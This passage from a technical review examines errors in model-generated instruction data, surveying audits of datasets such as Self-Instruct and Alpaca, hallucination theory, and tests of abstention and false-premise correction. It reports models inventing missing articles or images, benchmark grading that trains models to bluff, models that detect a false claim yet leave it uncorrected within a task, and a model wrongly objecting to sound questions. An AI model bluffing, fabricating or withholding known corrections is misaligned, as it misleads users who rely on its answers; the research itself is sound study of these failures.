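The ToolBench result is good evidence that faulty instructions in generated data make the student model perform worse. But the filter removed three kinds of fault together, so the effect of missing details alone is unknown. The researchers had also repaired or discarded the vague requests in the ToolBench test set, so the test could not show whether the student would ask for missing details or invent them.

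### Answerability checks in FANNO

Later pipelines check instructions as they produce them. In *FANNO*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2024) had an open model, Mistral-7B, write instructions inspired by web documents. Such instructions can be incomplete in a new way, by referring to a document that the student will never see. The researchers therefore told the generator in its prompt that whoever answers cannot see the paragraph, and banned phrases such as "based on the provided information".

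The same model then scores each of the first instructions 0 or 1 on three questions. It rejects instructions that are about recent events or private people, or that are not logical, practical and understandable. Zhu and colleagues treat the last question as the check for answerability, but its wording does not mention missing information. Its two examples of bad instructions are a muddled question about dairy-free diets and an essay assignment that combines unrelated tasks.

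Human experts rated two samples of 200 generated instructions each. They gave 18 instructions in one sample (9%) and 24 in the other (12%) the lowest grade, which covered faults such as being unanswerable or lacking information. One of the bad instructions was a question about what percentage of the people at a neighbourhood forum's launch joined during the event, but it included no attendance figures. Asking for the missing details one by one, as Iskander and colleagues did, would probably reveal this fault.

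### Do these examples teach a model to invent?

The worry is that a student trained on the 63 bears will learn to make up missing articles. The argument has four premises:

1. Generated data contain incomplete instructions.
2. The answers usually fill the gap instead of asking about it.
3. A student that imitates these answers will treat new incomplete requests the same way.
4. Without these examples, the student would ask more often.

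The evidence for the first premise is strong. The second fits the Alpaca examples, but none of these studies counted how often it holds. The third and fourth are untested. None of the work discussed here includes a direct test, which would train two otherwise identical student models on generated data, one with the incomplete instructions and one without, and compare how often each asks for the missing information.

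The closest evidence comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Some of the mathematics and science questions are ordinary problems with everything before the final question deleted. A response counted as abstaining if the model expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or said that it didn't know.

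They also followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through the stages of its training. During instruction tuning, abstention dropped sharply on questions with missing context but tended to rise on most other kinds, such as questions based on false premises.

The timing fits the argument, but Kirichenko and colleagues suggest the cause may instead be that the training data contains too few questions with missing context. In that case the student always answers because it has never seen an example where asking was right, and deleting the 63 bears would not help. They did not test this explanation either.

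Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, varied the training mix in reinforcement learning, where a model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones. They trained four models on competition mathematics and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. When every training problem was answerable, the models refused at most 16% of the questions in any of three unanswerable test sets. When they replaced 10% of the problems with incomplete or otherwise unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for refusing those, three of the models refused 79% to 85% of unanswerable word problems. The smallest model's refusal rate barely changed, at 4%.

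The gain carried over from mathematics to factual questions. Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell only slightly, though one model lost 10 points on a 40-question competition test. The first training set contained no incomplete problems with invented answers, yet the models trained on it still answered almost everything. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation more than the worry that models learn to invent answers from bad examples. However, instruction tuning works by imitation, so the result may not apply to it.

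Another possibility is that models detect the problem but answer anyway. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found a pattern in models' internal activity that separates answerable mathematics and code questions from impossible ones before the model generates any text. Strengthening or weakening that pattern changed how often the models acknowledged the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap between detection and response in reasoning models. Du and Hu's impossible questions, such as the cotangent of −540°, have no valid answer, so the finding may not apply to questions that are only missing a fact. If it does, training may only need to teach models to act on problems they already detect. That would help explain why 10% of the data was enough for Song and colleagues.

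Whatever the cause, models newer than Alpaca still behave this way. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described the absent images more than 60% of the time. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on science questions with the images removed, and the models noted the missing images in only 9.2% of responses.

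Some newer models do much better, at least on Anthropic's own tests. The company checks its Claude models for "input hallucinations", which include inventing the content of missing inputs, as *Honesty & Hallucinations* explains. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, responded honestly to 93.8% of prompts that referred to missing context. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the score suggests that developers can train models to largely avoid inventing what is missing.

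### Vague instructions that belong in the data

Real users also leave out needed information. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent. In 203 cases, the researcher reworded a query after seeing the answer, and 176 of the final versions contained information missing from the first. The missing information was most often the scope, such as a period or a place. People often leave out what seems obvious to them, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). A student trained only on complete instructions would be badly prepared for such users.

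Wen and colleagues also removed details from research questions and gave them to three agents. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that details were missing. Their reports met fewer of the user's needs, but their citations supported their claims about as often as before. An agent that can search may respond to a vague request with true statements that answer the wrong question, whereas text-davinci-003 had no article to search for and made one up.

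This objection is right about the instructions, but the answers are still faulty. "Write a tweet summarizing this article" would be a useful training example if the answer asked for the article. Developers can make such examples on purpose by deleting a fact from a complete problem, so that they know what is missing. Song and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to do this. Of the problems they checked, 87% of o3-mini's were unanswerable, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes instruction tuning on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, to teach a model to decline and then identify the missing information.

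A student model can also learn to ask too many questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models only prompted to clarify either questioned every request or asked something too vague to help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that in software tasks, extra questions often failed to improve results or made them worse, while taking more of the user's time. Good training answers therefore need to ask for missing details in some cases and not in others. A model can't answer the pharmacist until it knows which two medicines are meant, but it can sort ten fruits without asking anything.

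## How often the answers are wrong

An instruction can be complete and on the right subject and still get a wrong answer. Researchers estimate how often this happens by checking a sample of generated examples. Published failure rates range from about 5% to more than 40%, partly because the generators differ and partly because the checkers counted different things as failures.

### What a correct answer has to get right

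An answer is correct if its statements are true and it does what the instruction asked. It can fail in four ways, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues found an example of each in the Alpaca data:

| What fails | Instruction | Answer | The fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | What is the average air pressure of a human's lungs? | Between four and seven centimetres of water | Averaged over a breath, it is about the same as the pressure of the air outside. |
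| Calculation | Calculate the average of 10, 12 and 15. | 12.67 | It is 12.33. |
| Compliance | Find the greatest common factor of 2, 4 and 2008. | The greatest common factor of 2, 4 and 8 is 2. | The answer is about different numbers. |
| Validity over time | What is the average annual salary for a customer service developer? | Around $74,508 | Salaries change, so the figure goes out of date. |

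The greatest common factor of the original three numbers is also 2, so a checker who looked only at the final number would accept that answer. Other compliance failures are easier to see, such as a three-letter abbreviation when the instruction specified two letters, or code for calculating an average instead of the requested average. For a poem or a birthday message, there is little to check besides compliance.

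An answer that depends on the date can be true when the generator writes it but false by the time the student model gives it to a user. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore told their annotators to prefer a question about the 46th president of the United States to one about the current president.

Checkers make mistakes too. In one example from the same guidelines, the task is to name the most popular song released in 2020. Weber-Genzel and colleagues accept "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and reject "The Box" by Roddy Ricch because it came out in 2019, although "Blinding Lights" also came out that year.

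### Two audits of 200 examples

Wang and colleagues based their quality figures for Self-Instruct on 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance of each. One of the authors judged all of them:

| What the author checked | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The instruction sets a task that makes sense | 92% |
| The input suits that task | 79% |
| The answer is both correct and acceptable | 58% |
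| The example passes on all three counts | 54% |

A different random sample of 200 would have given slightly different percentages. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* examples, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.58 and *n* = 200, the margin is 0.068, or about 7 percentage points, so the share of acceptable answers in the whole dataset probably lies between 51% and 65%. This margin covers only sampling error, so the true figure could lie outside this range if the author who judged the answers was too generous or too strict.

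Some of the other 42% of answers were responses to flawed questions. If an instruction makes no sense, or the input doesn't fit it, hardly any answer would be acceptable. In the table, the instruction was invalid in 8% of the examples and the input in 21%, so both were valid in 71% to 79%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The instruction, input and answer were all valid in only 54%. GPT-3 therefore gave an unacceptable answer to a sound question in 17% to 25% of all examples, or 24% to 32% of those with sound questions.

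A second early dataset has a similar error rate. To build *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned successor to GPT-3, and needed only 15 human-written examples. Their program showed the model three of these at a time and asked for a fourth. They added some randomness to the model's word choice for instructions and inputs, to get variety. For the answers, they always took the most probable next word, because they wanted accuracy there more than creativity.

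They then checked 200 random examples by hand and found 113 of them (56.5%) correct. They assigned each of the other 87 to one fault:

- 9 had an incomprehensible instruction.
- 35 had an input that did not match the instruction.
- 43 had a wrong answer.

Of the 156 examples with a sound question, 43 (28%) had a wrong answer, which is in the middle of the range for Self-Instruct. It is a little surprising that the error rate was not clearly lower, since text-davinci-002 was better at following instructions than plain GPT-3 and the program generated the answers more carefully. But the tasks were different, and a real difference of several points could go unnoticed in samples this small.

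Honovich and colleagues argue that many of the faulty examples are still informative. They illustrate this with a puzzle whose instruction refers to a list of countries and capitals, but whose input contains only a clue, that "this capital city is on two different continents". The model answered "Istanbul, Turkey". They marked the example as incorrect because the list was missing, but counted the answer in its favour because Istanbul lies in both Europe and Asia. However, the capital of Turkey is Ankara. The researchers missed this mistake, which is much like Alpaca's about Dar es Salaam, even though they were looking for errors.

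### Questions with one right answer

*Unnatural Instructions* and Self-Instruct both mix open-ended tasks with factual ones, so an overall error rate doesn't show how the two kinds of task differ. Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) separated them in *Under the Surface*, annotating 800 examples, 200 chosen at random from each of four datasets: Self-Instruct, Unnatural Instructions, a cleaned version of Alpaca, and GPT-4-LLM, a later set that uses GPT-4. They called a task closed if it had a specific, objective answer and open if it was exploratory, subjective or creative.

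Closed tasks had more errors, so the examples that teach a model to answer factual questions are less reliable. This is a problem for developers whose users need facts. Das and colleagues put the error rates of Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions at close to 50%, which is consistent with the original audits.

Part of the gap in error rates between closed and open tasks may arise because annotators notice errors more easily in closed tasks. "Identify which countries border with each other" has one right answer for Canada and the United States, so an annotator can easily see that "(a)", the answer in the Self-Instruct data, is wrong. An annotator is much less likely to mark a dull or slightly inaccurate essay on friendship as wrong. The gap therefore doesn't show that the generators answer open questions more accurately.

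Some errors in this count don't involve a wrong answer. Das and colleagues used four labels: incomprehensible instruction, inconsistent input, incorrect answer, and an answer inconsistent with the instruction. Their example of an incomprehensible instruction is a request to describe a photo that isn't there. The answer in the dataset is that the model cannot see photos, followed by a request for a description. Their example of an inconsistent input is a request to find the sentences that disprove a statement, with no sentences supplied, and the answer is that the sentences are missing. Both answers are what a good assistant should say, so an estimate of how often the answers are wrong should count them as correct.

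Other cases depend on the annotator's idea of common sense. One task asks whether the events in a text could happen. In the text, someone's keys are lying on top of a car while the group goes swimming. The dataset's answer is "No". Das and colleagues marked it wrong because people might leave their keys there in an area with little car theft.

### Six kinds of error in Donkii

Weber-Genzel and colleagues took a stricter approach in Donkii, their collection of errors in three instruction datasets. A language model wrote only one of the three, Alpaca. Volunteers had already corrected part of Alpaca in the open-source project AlpacaDataCleaned, using manual checks and automatic rules. The researchers took 300 Alpaca examples that were missing from the cleaned version and paired each with the most similar example in it.

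Three of the authors then judged each pair without knowing which example came from which version. They counted an error only if all three agreed, after discussion, that one example was clearly better because the other contained a mistake. The guidelines told them to be lenient when in doubt. They sorted the mistakes into six categories:

| Category | What it covers | Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|
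| Incorrect output | An empty answer, an answer in the wrong form, or one that does not follow the instruction | 13 |
| Factual knowledge and mathematics | False facts, bad arithmetic, and answers that depend on the date | 14 |
| Noise | Stray text, such as "No input required." in the input field | 77 |
| Underspecified input | Missing information | 13 |
| Model-modality mismatch | A need for images, tables or web pages | 29 |
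| Formatting | Missing spaces and misplaced punctuation | 0 |

Formatting errors are absent because the Alpaca guidelines said to ignore them. They were common in one of the human-built datasets.

Only 27 of the 146 examples, those in the top two rows, concern wrong answers, which is less than a fifth. But the sample started from the volunteers' corrections, so wrong answers may still be common in Alpaca. Volunteers can find "No input required." with a simple search, but to find a false statement they have to know the truth or look it up.

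In one arithmetic error, text-davinci-003 gave the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4. Its explanation used the right method and the correct sum, 34, but gave 34 divided by 5 as 6.4 instead of 6.8. A reader who skimmed the explanation would probably accept the answer.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that even expert annotators sometimes missed crucial details and changed their minds after discussing an example. An annotator working alone, as in the Self-Instruct audit, has nobody to point out what they missed, so such audits may undercount errors, especially subtle ones like 6.4.

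### Looking for errors in the training process

Reading every example is slow, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether they could find the errors by tracking a model as it trained on the data. A model that has learned from thousands of mostly right answers should assign a lower probability to a wrong one.

During training, the model assigns a probability to each token, roughly a word or part of a word, in the answer that the dataset gives. Let *p*ₑ,ₗ be the probability of token *l* on pass *e* through the data, for an answer with *L* tokens and a training run with *E* passes. The detector's error score is

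*P*μ = −(1/*E*) Σₑ (1/*L*) Σₗ *p*ₑ,ₗ

The score is the negative of the average probability, so the examples to which the model assigns the lowest average probability score highest. A person would then check the examples in order, starting with the highest score.

The researchers scored the detector's ranking by average precision. A perfect ranking, with all the errors at the top, scores 100, and a random ranking scores about the percentage of errors in the test set. On Alpaca, the best version of the detector scored 55.4, against 45.1 for a random ranking, so someone working down its list would find errors only a little faster than by picking examples at random. The detector did far better on a dataset into which the researchers had inserted artificial errors, such as answers swapped between questions, scoring 84.3 against 50.0 for a random ranking.

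Averaging probably explains some of the weakness. Alpaca answers in this test were 44 words long on average. If each word is one token, and the model gives the right number a probability of 0.9 and the wrong number 0.05, the error lowers the average probability by 0.85/44, or about 0.02, which ordinary differences between answers would easily hide. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a score that uses only the least likely token, which should avoid this problem. It did worse, reaching at most 51.3 on Alpaca, perhaps because correct answers also contain unlikely words, such as names.

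The overall score is a little unfair to the detector, however, because more than half of the Alpaca errors were noise, on which it did barely better than a random ranking (49.8 against 48.4). It did much better than random on factual and mathematical errors (55.7 against 29.8) and on incorrect outputs (62.6 against 37.0), although there were only 14 and 13 of these errors, respectively.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also ran a small test of whether errors in the data affect the model trained on it. They trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on 6,985 examples, about 8% of them faulty, and a second copy on the same set with the faulty examples corrected. On new tasks, the copy trained on corrected data scored 35.9 on ROUGE-L and the other scored 35.7. The copy trained on the errors even correctly answered some questions that had wrong answers in its training data.

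This test used data from Super-NaturalInstructions, which people built, so the result may not apply to mistakes made by language models. ROUGE-L also gives little weight to one wrong number in an otherwise matching answer. The researchers did find a case in which errors in the training data seemed to affect a model. T0, an older instruction-tuned model, always gave an empty reply to one prompt asking whether two questions meant the same thing, and the answer to that prompt was always empty in its training data. A model can learn an error that appears every time, even if a few scattered errors may have little effect.

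### Advice for students going abroad

The examples in these audits were mostly short, general tasks. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) examined data for a specialised use, advising students who want to study abroad. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote all 6,941 answers in the dataset's 2,676 conversations in 2024. A program produced the questions by filling templates with random countries, degrees and sources of funding. Some combinations made no sense, such as a master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical School, which doesn't offer one.

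Hosen's program checked the form of the data thoroughly:

- Every conversation had the right structure, with the student and the adviser taking turns.
- No field was empty.
- There were no duplicate conversations, or even near-duplicates.
- Only four answers repeated others in the same conversation.

By these measures, the dataset was almost perfect. None of the checks compared an answer with the facts.

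In a later revision of the paper, Hosen added an audit of 40 randomly chosen training answers. A Claude model judged the answers and had to tie each disputed claim to an outside source. It found a clearly false or invented claim in 11 of the 40 answers (27.5%). The count rose to 16 (40%) when Hosen included errors the model was less sure of, such as an invented minimum test score. The most common fault was a specific, official-sounding detail that Gemini had made up.

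Because the sample has only 40 answers, the 95% intervals are wide, from 16% to 43% for the stricter count and from 26% to 55% for the looser one. No person checked the judge's verdicts, so its mistakes could have made the measured rates too high or too low. Even an error rate of 16% would be a serious problem in a dataset that passed every automatic test, because students could act on what the trained model tells them about visas and health insurance.

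**The effect on the student model.** Hosen trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model that could already follow instructions, on 2,274 of the conversations. Hosen then gave the original and the trained model the same 50 new questions. A Claude model, not knowing which answer came from which model, scored both:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 3) | 2.14 | 1.74 |
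| Helpfulness (0 to 3) | 2.14 | 1.82 |
| Questions on which the judge preferred its answer | 23 | 9 |
| Similarity to Gemini's answers (BERTScore) | 0.098 | 0.161 |

The judge had no preference on the other 18 questions. Training made the model's answers more like Gemini's but less accurate, so a developer who measured only similarity would have concluded that the training succeeded.

The accuracy scores differed on 18 questions, and the original model did better on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive of these against official sources and found four on which the trained model confidently stated something false and the original did not:

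- Harvard Medical School requires all applicants to take the GRE, a general test for graduate study. (It requires the MCAT, a medical admissions test.)
- International students in Australia can join Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after six months. (They generally cannot, and their visas require private cover.)
- Stanford offers a Bachelor of Medicine. (It does not.)
- Several named scholarships exist for Brazilians who want to study in Bangladesh. (Hosen found no evidence that they do.)

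The original model declined or hedged on two of the 50 questions and the trained model on one, so the original model did not win by avoiding questions. Hosen looked for errors among questions on which the judge had already scored the two models differently, so "four errors against none" is not an error rate.

To trace the trained model's errors, Hosen next searched the training answers on the same four topics and found similar errors on each. The closest match is about Medicare. According to one training answer, international students may become eligible after 12 months in Australia. The trained model's answer gave six months but repeated the false idea that students qualify by staying long enough. On scholarships, a training answer lists Brazil among the countries eligible for Commonwealth Scholarships, although Brazil is not in the Commonwealth.

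The other two matches are looser, because the paired errors are only of the same general kind. Hosen links the Stanford error to a training answer about a "Bachelor of Medicine at Oxford", but Oxford does award a medical degree with that name in its title, the BM BCh. The error about Harvard's tests corresponds to invented entry requirements for the non-existent data science degree.

Hosen rightly claims only that the errors in the data are enough to explain the model's errors, since the study does not show that they caused them. Training on any narrow dataset might make a model more willing to state specifics. To separate the two explanations, Hosen proposes comparing the trained model's accuracy on questions close to correct training answers with its accuracy on questions close to false ones. If the model got worse only near the false answers, the errors in the data would be the cause.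 Hosen has not run this test, and the existing results come from a single training run.

### A comparison with ordinary web text

People also write false statements, so an error rate for generated text is more informative when compared with the rate for human text. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) reports both rates, but for pretraining documents rather than instruction data. In its method, a 3-billion-parameter model learns how pairs of related documents differ, then writes new documents based on existing ones. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, describes the aim as helping a model get more out of a fixed amount of text without learning from an instruction-tuned model.

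The researchers sampled 10,000 documents from each of three sources and had a language model judge them. It first set aside documents with no checkable facts, such as opinion pieces and diaries. One of these was a generated blog post about the writer's aunt Leni. It then labelled the rest as factual or not:

| Source | Nothing to check | No factual error | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web documents | 31.44% | 66.74% | 1.81% |
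| Generated, smaller run | 34.43% | 50.47% | 15.09% |
| Generated, larger run | 31.91% | 59.43% | 8.65% |

The smaller run's generator started from 10 billion tokens of real text, and the larger run's started from 50 billion. With samples this large, the margin of error on the 15.09% is under one percentage point, so chance does not explain the drop to 8.65%. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* attributes the drop to the larger amount of real text, from which the generator could learn more facts.

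About a third of the documents contained no checkable facts, which lowers the error rates across all documents. Among documents with checkable facts, the judge found errors in 2.6% of the real ones, 23% of those from the smaller run and 13% of those from the larger one. One generated football article describes Chelsea as about to sell Cesc Fàbregas to Arsenal, a transfer that never happened.

The judge had no sources to check the document against, so it could detect only errors that contradicted information it already had. The absolute error rates are therefore uncertain. The comparison between real and generated text is more reliable because the same judge applied the same rules to both. It is still imperfect because the judge may detect a false claim about a famous footballer more easily than a small error in a report on a village council, and the two kinds of text may contain different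 amounts of each.

### Which figures can be compared

The audits differ in almost every respect that affects a failure rate. The table adds the check that Xu and colleagues made of their DS²-Instruct data:

| Audit | Generator | Sample | Judge | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3 | 200 examples | One author | An answer that is not correct and acceptable | 42% |
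| Honovich and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | 200 examples | The researchers | A fault in any part of the example | 43.5% |
| Hosen | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 40 answers | A language model, with sources | At least one false claim | 27.5% to 40% |
| *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* | A 3-billion-parameter model | 10,000 documents per run | A language model, without sources | A document with a factual error | 8.65% to 15.09% |
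| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | 500 examples | One author | An invalid answer | 5% to 9% |

Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been much more accurate than GPT-3 and still have had a similar failure rate, because its answers were longer. Self-Instruct answers averaged 19 words, and many contain a single claim or none. Hosen's are long, structured replies with headings and a list of steps, and one false claim is enough to fail the whole reply. If a generator gets 2% of its claims wrong, independently of one another, a reply with one claim fails 2% of the time and a reply with 20 claims fails 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, of the time.

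The low rate for Qwen2.5-72B needs the same caution. Xu and colleagues measured it on questions with short final answers that had already passed their agreement check. The Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions audits had no such filter on the answers.

Comparisons within one study are safer because the judge and the rules stay the same. These include comparisons of real documents with generated ones, and of Hosen's original model with the trained one. Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions are also reasonably comparable once the faulty questions are excluded, since both audits checked 200 examples for nearly the same things.

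These rates should not be applied to data from the leading models of late 2026, because the commercial and open generators in the table date from 2020 to 2024. Newer models are much less likely to get the mean of five small numbers wrong. But developers also ask them harder questions and get longer answers, so the share of answers with at least one error may not have fallen as fast as the models have improved.

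The hospital pharmacy would therefore have to audit its own data. If the true error rate were close to the 28% for sound questions in Unnatural Instructions, checking 200 answers would estimate it to within about 6 percentage points, and checking about 860 would estimate it to within 3.

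## Why a model's answers to its own questions go wrong

Even without an audit, the design of the basic pipeline gives good reason to expect wrong answers:

1. The generator writes text that is likely to follow its prompt, whether or not that text is true.
2. No step in the pipeline consults a source outside the generator.
3. Some questions ask about things the generator never learned.
4. The format calls for an answer every time.
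5. The filters check only the form of an example.

If all of this holds, the generator writes some false answers and the pipeline keeps most of them. The data should therefore contain at least the errors that the generator makes when it answers a person's questions from memory. It may contain more, because a program that makes up questions can write some about things that don't exist.

Self-Instruct, as Wang and colleagues published it, has no step for looking anything up, and nearly all its filters check the form of the text.

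### Likely answers and true ones

Pretraining adjusts a model to give high probability to the text in its corpus. The standard measure of its error is the average of −log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a piece of text *x* from the corpus. This formula does not depend on whether *x* is true. If a popular mistake appears in the corpus more often than the truth, the model's error is lower when it gives the mistake a higher probability than the truth.

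Randomness in word choice adds further errors. Hosen generated the study-abroad answers at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely words but still allows less likely ones. Suppose Gemini gives the right word a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. This temperature raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the wrong word still comes up 36% of the time. Always taking the most likely word would prevent this error, but not when the wrong word is the more likely one. Honovich and colleagues always took the most likely word, and over a quarter of their sound questions still got wrong answers.

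### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out the way it can work out the plural of a word it has never seen. The date has to be in its training data. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining produces errors on such facts even if every statement in the corpus is true. The number of errors depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once.

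Suppose a corpus contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two village doctors have one each. The singleton rate, the share of statements whose fact appears only once, is 2/10, or 20%. The model may well reproduce both doctors' birthdays correctly, but their single mentions indicate how many other people the corpus missed. Alan Turing devised the estimate that, in a large sample, this rate is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. At a rate of 20%, about a fifth of further birthday questions would concern someone whose birthday was not in the corpus.

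The theorem turns this into a lower limit on the error rate. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate and *N* is the number of training examples. *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

If the singleton rate is 20% and a calibrated model is trained on 100 million examples, the lower limit on its error rate is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, so at least 18% of its responses must be false. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, close to this minimum. With a million examples, the minimum drops to 7.7%. With 10,000, the calculated limit is below zero, so the result no longer guarantees that the model will make any errors.

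A model is calibrated in this sense if the text it gives a high probability makes up the same share of its own output as of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ, the difference between these two shares, towards zero, because a model with a larger δ could lower its training error just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that answered everything with "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would be badly miscalibrated because the training text is full of answers.

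An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include questions or the option of not answering. According to the summary in *Innovation* (2026), a calibrated model's rate of false statements in that version is roughly the "missing mass", the total probability of the facts missing from its training text. A bigger corpus therefore helps only to the extent that it reduces the missing mass.

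The theorem applies only to calibrated models, so it fits Self-Instruct, whose generator was a plain pretrained model, better than Alpaca, whose generator had further training that could have taught it to decline to answer. The error rate also holds only if people ask about each fact about as often as the corpus mentions it. A hospital pharmacy that wants one question on every licensed medicine will give obscure medicines a much larger share of its questions than they have in the corpus, so it should expect more errors.

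### The demand for an answer

Instruction-tuned models can say "I don't know", but much of their development discourages it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. They argue that optimising models for such tests trains them to bluff.

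The wording of a prompt can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* test has 1,000 short factual questions. In August 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction that calls the test "a guessing game" and asks for a single best guess. The average share of questions that models declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%.

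Generation prompts are rarely that blunt, but the early ones gave the model no way to decline. A developer using a generator like Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid many false answers by letting it decline and then dropping the questions it declined. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro decline would make little difference on its own.

### Outdated facts

A model can also be wrong about something its corpus mentions thousands of times. If a welfare payment stayed the same for five years and changed a month before the corpus was collected, most pages will give the old amount. The singleton theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the corpus contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues list faulty training text as a separate cause, which they call "garbage in, garbage out".

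The problem persists in current chatbots. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and checked the responses to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed policy changes. Several also described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but the errors concerned matters such as rights and entitlements, where people are likely to rely on the answer.

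### Questions with false premises

Some questions contain a mistake, and the only right answer is to correct it. Hosen's random templates produced the data science degree at Harvard Medical School. They could also pair an MBBS, the medical degree awarded in Britain and India, with the United States, where medical schools award the MD.

A model that can spot the error won't necessarily point it out. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, collected 300 false claims and gave each one to eight models in two ways. In one, the claim stood alone. In the other, it was part of a routine task with a background, a required format and an instruction not to add unrequested comments. An invented equivalent would be a request for a one-page leaflet, with no extra remarks, on how naloxone treats paracetamol poisoning. These are the results for five of the models:

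| Model | Corrected the claim alone | Corrected it within a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The drop is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues created up to ten versions of the task for each claim and reported how many tries it took before a model complied, so complying once seems to have counted as a failure. The models were also following an instruction not to add comments. Still, GPT-5.1 usually didn't correct these claims, even though it could correct nearly all of them.

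Chen and colleagues then examined the internals of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. It assigned the false words about as low a probability within a task as on their own, which they take as a sign that it still detected the error. That evidence is fairly weak, since unusual but true words would also be improbable in both settings. Stronger evidence is that they could restore the corrections without retraining. They computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between cases where it corrected a claim and cases where it complied, then added that difference while the model wrote its answer. On tasks where it had made no corrections, it now made them 58.2% of the time.

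Hosen's prompt resembles these tasks. It described Gemini as an experienced study-abroad adviser, included the student's question, and required headings and a final section called "Action Steps". Gemini had to write that section even if the student asked about a degree that doesn't exist and there were no steps to take. For the student's next question, the program gave Gemini a summary of its previous answer and an instruction to build on it, so an invented degree could last for the whole conversation.

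Telling the generator to challenge false premises can add far more errors than it removes. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a trial of this instruction with Llama 3.1 (8B), on 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. The model contested 74% of the false premises, but it also objected to 57% of the sound questions, in one case by wrongly denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. At those rates, if 50 of a developer's 1,000 questions had a false premise, the model would object to 37 of them and to about 540 of the 950 sound ones.

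A classifier that reads the model's internal activity can help choose which questions to challenge. When one picked 35% of the questions, wrongful objections fell to 14%, but the model challenged only 42% of the false premises.

Larger and newer models handle false-premise questions better. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview responded honestly to 80.0% of them in Anthropic's test, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

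### Choosing easy questions and checking the answers

A model can write questions that it can't answer, because it writes each instruction without any test of whether it can answer it. An undirected model does favour common subjects, which may make its questions easier for it to answer, but GPT-3 still gave unacceptable answers to at least 24% of the sound questions in its own data.

A model that avoided every hard question would leave gaps in the instruction data, and filling them would bring back the errors. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies this trade-off between avoiding invalid output and covering all valid output. As Kalai and colleagues summarise this line of work, a model that goes beyond its training text must, for broad classes of languages, either produce some invalid text or omit some valid text.

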